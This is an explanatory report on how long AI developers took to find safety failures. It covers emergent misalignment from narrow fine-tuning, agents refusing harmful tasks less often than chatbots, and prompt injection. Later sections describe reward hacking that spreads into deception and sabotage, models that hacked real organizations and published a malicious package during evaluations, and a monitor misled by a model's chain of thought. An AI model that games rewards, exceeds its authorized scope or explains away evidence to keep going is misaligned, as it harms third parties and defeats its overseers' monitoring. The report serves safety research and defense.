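That refusal explains much of the delay, because a developer who tested this model with a standard set of harmful requests might have passed it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) later had the same problem with StrongREJECT in *An Emergent Mirage*. It gave no strong signal on models of this kind, because the misbehavior shows up mainly in answers to harmless questions.

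The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on 48 that the team had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared in Betley's control, which presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect apparently depended on the intention that the examples implied.

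OpenAI had opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o on August 20, 2024, so the experiment had been possible on that model for six months. GPT-3.5 Turbo also showed the effect, at lower rates, and customers had been able to fine-tune it for 18 months. Somebody could therefore have noticed the effect at any time in those 18 months, although it was easy to see only in the last six.

Fine-tuning was already common during the wait, so a lack of it does not explain the delay. By OpenAI's count, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on its service by April 2024. But a company that has trained a model to write code will test it on code, and presumably has no reason to ask it about its wishes. In the waiting-time model, *r* was close to zero for the questions that would have revealed the problem. OpenAI was also testing customers' models itself. *Fine-tuning now available for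 GPT-4o* (2024) says that the company continuously ran automated safety evaluations on them, but does not say what the evaluations contained. If they counted refusals, they could easily have missed the problem.

### What follow-up work has established

The effect is real and does not depend on code. In June 2025, researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40% of the time after training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, Quanta reported. In the same month, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reported OpenAI's own tests. Incorrect advice in each of eight fields, from law to car maintenance, made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtle errors did slightly more harm than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had the same result. (Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not cause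 broad misalignment in their tests, though it did increase deception.)

OpenAI's researchers also repeated the advice experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Emergent misalignment therefore can't just be the loss of refusals learned in safety training.

The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad examples strengthens the malicious ones. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into millions of features, and looked for those that had grown stronger. One, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers could sometimes detect misalignment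 from this feature before they could detect it by questioning the model.

Work in 2026 supports this explanation. Nadaf found a similar structure in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout the training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size changed nothing. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which limits its use as a remedy. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found features of this kind in four open models. Strengthening one produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Training on related text written by people did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers made from the same text did. A customer who trains on documents written by people may therefore run less risk than one who trains on another model's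 output.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured rates of 27% to 35% for three kinds of bad advice, on 168 questions. These rates are not comparable with Betley's 6% because both the questions and the training differed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the misbehavior varies considerably from question to question and can be partly predicted from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Nadaf could not reproduce the result of the security-course control in the model's answers. Misaligned replies were, if anything, more common with the course framing (4.5% to 8.0%) than without it (1.8% to 5.2%).

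Researchers disagree about whether the damage is easy to repair. OpenAI's researchers used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first got a similar result in Qwen2.5 14B with only 40 examples. Then they noticed that their safe answers were much longer than their unsafe ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), retraining on harmless data brought only a partial recovery.

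Outsiders will soon be unable to repeat these experiments on OpenAI's models. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's schedule of withdrawals, the company closed fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. This removes both the risk from customers' fine-tuning and the means of studying it on these models. Open models can still be fine-tuned, so they still carry the risk and can be used to study it.

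### A case in which safety training lasted

The main counter-evidence is *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, first posted March 2026). Plaut expected later training to erode safety in agents, as it had in chat models, but 84% of the safety gains survived.

Plaut used 144 tasks with simulated tools, most of them legitimate requests that an agent could carry out carelessly. One asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much larger. A safe agent checks the records or asks, and an unsafe one guesses. Another model scored safety and helpfulness separately, from 0 to 3. The four open models in the study did badly on safety at the start, so Plaut first trained them to be safe on half of the tasks, then trained them to be helpful, and tested them on the other half. The share of safety that persisted was:

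> (safe then helpful − helpful only) / (safe only − helpful only)

Each term is the safety score of a model with that training. Suppose helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.5 and safety training alone gave 2.5. A persistence of 84% would then mean that a model trained for safety and then for helpfulness scored 2.34. The baseline is a model trained only for helpfulness, not the developer's original model, so the 84% cannot be compared with the before-and-after rates of Qi and colleagues.

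The set-up differs in other ways that could matter more. Safety here means acting carefully, which often overlaps with being helpful, whereas refusing is the opposite of helping. Plaut's safety training was also recent and used the same kind of task as the test. The training method, direct preference optimization, learns from pairs of better and worse answers while keeping the model close to its previous version, a restraint missing from the formula for ordinary fine-tuning. Plaut doubts that this restraint explains the result, because the safety training had it too and still changed the models much more than the later training did.

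Plaut has not ruled out a simpler explanation, which is that the helpfulness training may have been weak. When the models learned helpfulness first and safety second, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains survived on average. Safety training therefore prevailed in either order, which fits this explanation. The study also covers only one benchmark and models of at most 14 billion parameters. Plaut presents it as a new line of inquiry that does not contradict the results for chat.

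## How long did it take to find that models safe in chat act unsafely with tools?

It took 16 months, counted from June 2023. That month, OpenAI added function calling to its service for developers, which let any developer connect its models to their own tools. In October 2024, two research teams reported that the same model refused fewer harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot. The lag is 19 months if counted from March 2023, when OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services.

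With function calling, a developer describes each tool to the model, and the model replies with the name of a tool and the details to pass to it, such as the address and text of an email. The developer's program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. June is the better starting date because from then on outsiders could supply the harmless imitations of dangerous tools that the tests needed.

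### Early tests of something else

In September 2023, Ruan and colleagues released ToolEmu, the source of the 144 tasks that Plaut later used. It uses a language model to simulate the tools by making up the output a real system would return. ToolEmu could expose careless tool use within three months of function calling's release. But because the users in its tasks mean no harm, it could not show whether models that refused harmful requests in chat would also refuse them when using tools.

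Other researchers came closer to this finding. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) credits Pelrine and colleagues with observing in December 2023 that tool calling could make GPT models easier to jailbreak. In July 2024, Wu and colleagues put AdvBench requests through function calls, but the harm was still in the text the model wrote. The lag would be 6 months if the first of these counts as the discovery, or 13 months if the second does. The 16-month lag is for harm done through a series of actions, compared with the same model's behavior in chat.

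### The same model as chatbot and as agent

AgentHarm, built by researchers at Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories of harm. One task is to find a seller of forged passports and order a passport, which takes a search, a visit to a web page and an email. The tools are simulated, and each task needs two to eight of them. Most of the grading uses fixed checks, such as whether the email went to the right address.

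Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart, which makes it possible to tell refusal from inability. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and scored 90.1% on the rest, about the same as its 89.9% on the harmless ones. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the harmful tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%. Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.9%, but it scored only 42.7% on the harmless tasks.

A low refusal rate alone doesn't show a failure to generalize, because a model might refuse just as little in chat. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore wrote similar requests that a model could answer in text, without tools:

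| Model | Refused as agent | Refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/44, so each is probably based on 44 requests. If so, GPT-4o refused ten more requests in chat than as an agent, and each Claude model refused three more. A difference of three requests could easily be chance for any one model, although all four models refused more often in chat.

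Part of the gap may also come from the agent's standing instructions, which told it to complete the request and not to ask follow-up questions. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal requests, GPT-4o's refusals on the main test rose from 48.9% to 82.6%. GPT-4o could evidently recognize most of these tasks as harmful, so the failure looks more like the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described than an inability to recognize harm.

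The other October study, by Kumar and colleagues, found a much larger gap with an agent that operates a web browser. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), GPT-4o's attack success rate without a jailbreak was 12% in chat and 74% in the browser, a difference of 62 percentage points, compared with 23 for the same model in AgentHarm. The two studies used different requests and measures, so they establish the direction of the effect much better than its size. The survey also describes a web agent, tested by Chiang and colleagues in 2025, that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them on its own.

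Some agents were capable enough to test by January 2024, so weak agents do not explain all of the delay. AgentHarm included a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from that month, which refused only 0.8% of the harmful tasks and scored 67.7% on the harmless ones. (In Qi and colleagues' chat tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo had rarely given the most harmful kind of answer to plain requests, although those were different requests.) Even counting from January 2024, a cautious starting date, the failure was testable for nine months.

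Running the test was not the obstacle either, since one pass through the public tasks took about ten minutes and cost $1 to $4 for GPT-4o. Writing the test was harder. The researchers wrote every task by hand because language models produced unrealistic ones. They also could not simply reuse the existing chat benchmarks, whereas Yong and colleagues had only needed to translate AdvBench to test another language.

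### Why refusals do not carry over to actions

Safety training mostly teaches a model which text to write. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) points out that the usual methods optimize for people's preferences between single outputs and ignore the cumulative consequences of a series of tool calls. A person ranking two replies can see that one contains a threat, but can't tell whether an instruction to send a file to an address is harmful without knowing what the file contains and who will receive it.

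The first steps of a harmful task are often harmless, such as running a search or looking through a folder. By the time the purpose is clear, the model has already taken several steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to check every message for refusals because some came only after the agent had used several tools. GPT-4o sometimes continued with a task but changed its content, for example by posting a message that discouraged self-harm when the user had asked for one that encouraged it. A late refusal can still prevent harm that depends on the last step, but it can't undo earlier actions such as sending an email.

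The explanation that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response also applies here. Many companies let developers require the model to call a tool. With that setting on, refusal rates fell from 83.7% to 63.3% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 48.9% to 40.5% for GPT-4o, probably because the tool call takes the place of the opening words of a refusal.

A model can also refuse a request in its text and still issue the forbidden tool call, as happened in earlier work cited in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026). A grader who read only the text would have recorded a safe reply.

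Graders can make the opposite mistake by looking only at the final outcome. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents harmless "skills", which are reusable instructions for a type of task. On one benchmark, all five models became more accurate but also acted unsafely more often, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 25.0% to 46.0% for GPT-OSS 20B and from 66.7% to 82.0% for GPT-5.4 nano. In nearly half of the newly unsafe runs, the agent broke a safety rule without achieving the harmful goal, so a grader that checked only for completed harm would have missed them.

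Carelessness in agents is further evidence that chat safety training does not carry over to actions. Plaut's four models had been through their developers' safety training before they scored badly on the ToolEmu tasks. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites Plaut's study as direct support for the view that safety in chat does not fully transfer to agents. The poor starting scores support that view, but the finding that later safety gains persisted does not, because it compares agents only with other agents.

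### Hostile text is a separate problem

In prompt injection, a well-meaning user gives the agent a legitimate task, and hostile instructions reach it through a web page, email or file that it reads along the way. The agent should ignore those instructions and finish the task, whereas it should refuse a malicious user. Greshake and colleagues had described prompt injection by 2023, the year OpenAI opened its models to tools, so counting it as the same failure as obeying a malicious user would make the lag look far shorter.

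A test of whether an agent falls for false claims of authority can also pick up its failure to understand its permissions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes an agent, built on Llama 3.3 70B, that was allowed to send email only under certain conditions. When the conditions were restrictive, the agent sent the email 54.0% of the time if the incoming message claimed authority and 49.8% of the time if it was neutral. The false claim of authority added only about four percentage points, so most of the failure came from the agent's poor grasp of what it was allowed to do.

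### A model that would have passed in chat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which safety training fixed a model's behavior in chat but left it misaligned as an agent. They began with reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the task's designers did not intend. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, in one experiment the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive and sabotage in other situations.

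Anthropic then applied standard safety training with chat-like requests. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agent tasks. Online notes on the study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, call the model contextually misaligned and conclude that developers need to account for every environment where they will use a model.

A chat-only evaluation would have passed this model, however many tests it included, because training had rewarded good behavior on exactly the kind of request it would use. The score would have risen whether or not training had removed the model's underlying tendency to act unsafely.

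*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting" (telling the model during training that the hacking is acceptable). The success of more varied training suggests that ordinary safety training failed because it was too narrow.

Two later studies found related patterns. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it until a certain context appears. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), several fine-tuned models' scores fell by similar amounts on four standard benchmarks covering subjects such as dangerous knowledge, toxic language and truthfulness, but the models differed clearly in how they behaved as agents.

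How often ordinary training produces such a model is less certain. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the first part of Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models consistently learned to reward hack but only sometimes became misaligned. One small Olmo model gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of Betley's questions, yet behaved badly 65% of the time in a scenario where it could frame a colleague. In a second run, the rates were 3.5% and 39%. Their training ended with the programming tasks, so they did not test whether chat-like safety training would have hidden the problem.

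### Whether safety is harder to transfer than skill

More varied training fully solves the problem only if safe behavior carries over to tasks outside the training. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safe behavior carries over less readily than skill does, and that better training methods may not be enough. They reason that the relationship between a task and how to do it safely can be more complex than the relationship between a task and how to do it at all.

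They measure complexity with the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which the best action changes as the task changes:

> steepness = largest value of (change in best action) / (change in task)

Suppose a robot has to cross a room to reach a target. In an empty room, moving the target by 2 degrees changes the robot's best heading by 2 degrees, so the steepness is 1. Now suppose there is a pit in the middle. The safe heading might be 30 degrees to the left for a target 1 degree left of straight ahead, and 30 degrees to the right for a target 1 degree right. Moving the target by the same 2 degrees now changes the heading by 60 degrees, a steepness of 30. A robot that had practiced both routes and averaged them for a target in between would drive into the pit.

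The theorem concerns a simpler system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the agent's action and a disturbance. A task is a choice of which deviations are costly. The unsafe controller does best on average, and the safe one does best against the worst disturbance. Under certain conditions,

> steepness with safety ≥ *c* × steepness without, where *c* = α³ / [‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖² ‖*R*⁻¹‖)]

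*A* sets how much of the present state carries over, *B* sets how strongly actions affect the next state, and *R* sets the penalty for acting. The factor α is at most 1, and equals 1 when the system has a single dimension. In a one-dimensional system with *B* and *R* both equal to 1, *c* is about 17 for *A* = 0.01 but 0.67 for *A* = 0.25, which is too low to guarantee anything. The theorem therefore proves that safety can be much harder to transfer, but not that it always is. The guarantee is also strongest for systems in which the past stops having an effect almost at once, which describes software agents poorly. But in simulations, Slutzky and colleagues consistently found the safe mapping to be steeper, even where the theorem's conditions did not hold.

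They also trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, and measured how far each agent's actions differed from its teacher's. The errors are comparable only within a setting:

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids marked regions | 0.6 | 145 |
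| | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model, customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the last setting, Llama 3.2 1B learned from GPT-5.2 to do tasks such as creating a customer account. The safe teacher also had to, for example, tell the user before saving personal information and warn about invalid email addresses. The student's error rose by 57% on new tasks with the safe teacher and by 7% with the unsafe one. This result is the most relevant, but it is also the smallest effect and comes from a very small model. The error measure counts every departure from the teacher, including harmless ones.

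Complexity can't explain every failure of this kind. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two nearly identical tasks in which an agent checks experimental data against statistical thresholds and writes a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. In both tasks, the safe action was to report the numbers honestly.

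### Transfer to eight unseen tool domains

In August 2026, Dai and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result. They trained a defense on 55 tasks that used a file system, then tested it on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including a database, a code-hosting site and online shops. In each task, a malicious user split a harmful goal into several requests that each looked plausible.

Before every action, the defense condenses the whole history into eight vectors and feeds them to the unchanged model. To train it, the researchers showed the same model each harmful goal in full, kept the replies in which it safely stopped, and taught the defense to produce such replies from the scattered version. They also ran the finished defense on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection. The table gives attack success rates:

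| Model | Eight new domains, undefended | Defended | Prompt injection, undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.0% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

The transfer to new domains is real, and it was not automatic. A rival defense adapted on the same 55 tasks left Qwen3.5 with an attack success rate of 25.4% in the new domains, and another left it at 51.9%. Nor did the new defense work by refusing everything, since it caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks. (By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.)

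The two papers conflict much less than they seem to, because the safe action in the multi-turn tests is always to stop. If the best action is the same for every harmful task, its steepness across those tasks is zero, and Slutzky and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect trouble. The safe teachers in their paper instead had to finish each job, with precautions that depended on the job. Prompt injection is closer to that case because the agent has to carry on with the user's task, and the defense helped far less there. That fits the theory, although injection also differs from the training tasks in where the hostile text comes from.

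Deciding whether to stop is itself a steep function at the border between harmful and harmless tasks, where one detail can reverse the right answer. Dai and colleagues' results do not show how the defense would handle pairs of tasks that differ only in such a detail. Plaut's results also count against a strong reading of the theory, since the models became much safer on ToolEmu tasks outside their training, where the right precaution varied from task to task. But all of those tasks came from the same benchmark. A better test would be to train an agent to take precautions in one tool domain and measure whether it takes the right ones in another.

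## Why do developers miss failures recorded in their own data?

Developers usually miss these failures because nobody reads the records, or because the people and programs that read them are looking for something else. In the earlier cases, most of the delay came before anyone ran the right test. In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during security tests, in one case about seven months earlier. Anthropic already had the logs from these tests, and when it finally searched them for signs of internet access, it found three of the four incidents by the next day.

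### Four incidents and their dates

Anthropic tests how well each new model can attack computer systems, partly to choose safeguards before release. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find secret information hidden on another machine. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises in which the incidents occurred. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released versions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

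| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts to review 141,006 test runs and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
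| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes them |
| August | Anthropic finds a set of transcripts that its search had missed, and the January incident among them |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident, after scanning about 481 million transcripts |

The delay between each incident and its discovery was:

| Model | Incident | Found | Delay |
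|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | about 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | probably April | July 24 | about 3 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | July 24 | under 4 months |
| Unreleased research model | probably June | July 24 | 3 to 8 weeks |

Two of these dates are inferences. Anthropic dated the earliest of the July incidents to April without saying which model was involved, but Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models. The research model's reasoning included June 2026 as the current date.

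These delays start when a failure enters the logs, whereas the discovery lag starts when a test first becomes possible. The January run shows that a test was possible by then, and Anthropic published the first count (six runs out of 141,006) on July 30, so the discovery lag was at least about six months.

### Why nobody saw them in the logs

Before July, Anthropic did not review most of these transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Anthropic says its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those built by third parties.

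A sample was unlikely to be enough. If reviewers read a random share *s* of the 141,006 runs, the chance that they read at least one of the six bad ones is:

> 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶

If reviewers read one run in twenty, they would have a 26% chance of reading at least one of the bad runs. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000. Each bad run also contained 10 to 34 hours of work, so a reviewer would have to recognize the problem in a very long record. To find a failure this rare, developers need to search every run for a sign that a program can check easily. In July, Anthropic learned of such a sign from OpenAI's disclosure, namely internet access where there should have been none.

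Months before, Anthropic had acknowledged in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview that automated monitoring did not cover most evaluations. The update added that Anthropic logged most of them, which made later investigation possible. The January incident had already happened when Anthropic published the update on April 7. Like OpenAI in its 2023 footnote about languages, Anthropic had written down a weakness without checking what was going wrong there.

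The three organizations affected by the July incidents did not alert Anthropic either. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The library's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but Anthropic learned what had happened only from its own logs.

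Even the targeted search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts so that it could publish quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff noticed the omission while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They then widened the search to training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A simple scan for public internet addresses reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

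The two searches could easily have missed the same cases, because both looked for the same sign and both relied on AI models to read the results. This weakens the capture-recapture inference that few cases remain when a second search finds only known ones. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

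### Good conduct that depended on clear signs

The models generally stopped when a target was clearly real and off limits. This behavior did not generalize to situations with conflicting evidence, where the instructions described a simulation but the network looked like the real internet.

Anthropic investigated this by restarting a model from some point in its log, sometimes with edited evidence, and watching what it did next. When Mythos 5 was restarted just before it committed to publishing the package, extra signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. It abandoned its original route in every rerun only when the evidence included an explicit line that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative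 in 22% of reruns.

Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of system output from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said so for about 1% of the pieces. It treated nearly all the rest as part of the simulation or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

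The model's own recent activity seems to be part of the reason. When researchers inserted a reminder that only named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped 55% of the time after one more turn of its own work, and 40% after three. Salmani and Lewis measured a similar decline in long conversations, where a model's earlier replies seemed to pull later ones in the same direction.

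Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated it as having agreed to take part. When researchers questioned the model at various points in the log, its answers described the company as real 89% of the time and its own actions as authorized 75% of the time. Evidence that the company was real did not change its behavior, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which it acted against the target from about 69% to 23%. Opus 4.7 would therefore have passed a test that checked only whether a model can tell reality from simulation.

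Three of the four incidents began after the model failed to complete the exercise as intended. Opus 4.7 could not find the secret information. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the exercise running. When researchers reran the research model's log and gave the model a clear way to quit, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. Much of the danger therefore came from impossible tasks that the model could not quit, which a test designer could have created deliberately.

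### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been told there was no internet access and had reasonably assumed that what they found was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been willing to risk harm for a narrow task.

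The July explanation rested largely on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic bases its revised view on the reruns, follow-up questions and an examination of the models' internal activity, though it considers the examination only weak evidence.

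An observation from July that Anthropic saw as consistent with newer models behaving better also looks weaker now. The research model had stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, but when researchers reran the log from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases.

The misreading also affects monitoring. Anthropic ran its automated monitor over the old logs to test whether it would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written explanation that everything was simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. The same monitor would have caught Opus 4.7. Reading every transcript in April would therefore have shortened the delay for some of the incidents, but perhaps not for the most serious one.

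### Why tests before release gave no warning

Anthropic audits its models before release, partly with automated tools, but it had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. It now plans tests that run for thousands of turns, contain impossible tasks or involve several agents. The exercises that went wrong were also pre-release tests, but they were designed to measure hacking skill, and a score for finding the secret information doesn't show where else the model looked for it.

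The training data also contained traces of the problem. Many training tasks are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior by claiming that a website or application was fake. It did so mostly in computer tasks where a flaw blocked the intended solution. Milder self-serving reasoning, such as deciding that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules, appeared in roughly 2% to 3% of episodes. Anthropic counted these cases only after the incidents, and wrote that it had not been tracking such reasoning closely before.

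The figures do not show that training caused the incidents. Self-serving reasoning did not become more common during training, and Anthropic found no single root cause. The clearest clue about Mythos 5 comes from two versions that Anthropic trained, one with and one without some early training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that it was blocked. The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

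In a later experiment, researchers gave a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training more tasks of this kind. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had therefore seen a weak warning before release, but had no test to show how much it mattered.

The new tests show the size of the problem, but their results are hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Those rates are much better than Mythos 5's but no better than those of Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%), both of which had been involved in real incidents. All the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise, because the automated tester was trying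 to provoke bad behavior.

In this test, the newer models acted harmfully only when they had concluded that the environment was fake, and they were right. It is unclear how they would behave if that conclusion were wrong. The UK AI Security Institute had separately seen Mythos 5 take unauthorized actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested.

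### Flawed training tasks and ignored warnings

Some failures begin in training, where developers have even more data and less time to read it. In reinforcement learning, a model practices in "environments", each with a task and a way of scoring the result. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already shown that reward hacking can generalize to sabotage and deception.

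Anthropic began building tools to catch such loopholes in early 2025, after discovering late in Claude Sonnet 3.7's training that the model had learned to exploit them. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to review each flag, and flaws accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

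In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic was able to find these problems once it prioritized finding them over producing new tasks. The freeze does not show how many flawed environments remained, and Anthropic says some still get past its checks.

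The company lost warnings in a similar way when it monitored the models' everyday internal work. One program flagged suspicious actions, and a second stage discarded 95% of the flags so that researchers could read the rest. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first program flagged both incidents, but neither flag reached the researchers, probably because the second stage selected for more dangerous kinds of misconduct.

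It is uncertain how much flawed environments contributed to the hacking incidents. Anthropic suspects that they played a part, and tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that could be exploited. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to hack rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. This shows that extensive reward hacking during training can produce such behavior, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the smaller amount that remained in ordinary training.

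### The chain of thought exposed to scoring

Anthropic also made an error that weakened one of its ways of noticing failures, which is to read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If the program that scores the model during training can see the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic therefore tries to hide the chain of thought from the scoring program.

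In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the scoring code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An early version of Opus 4.6 was already running in January, so the error probably went unreported for at least two months. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

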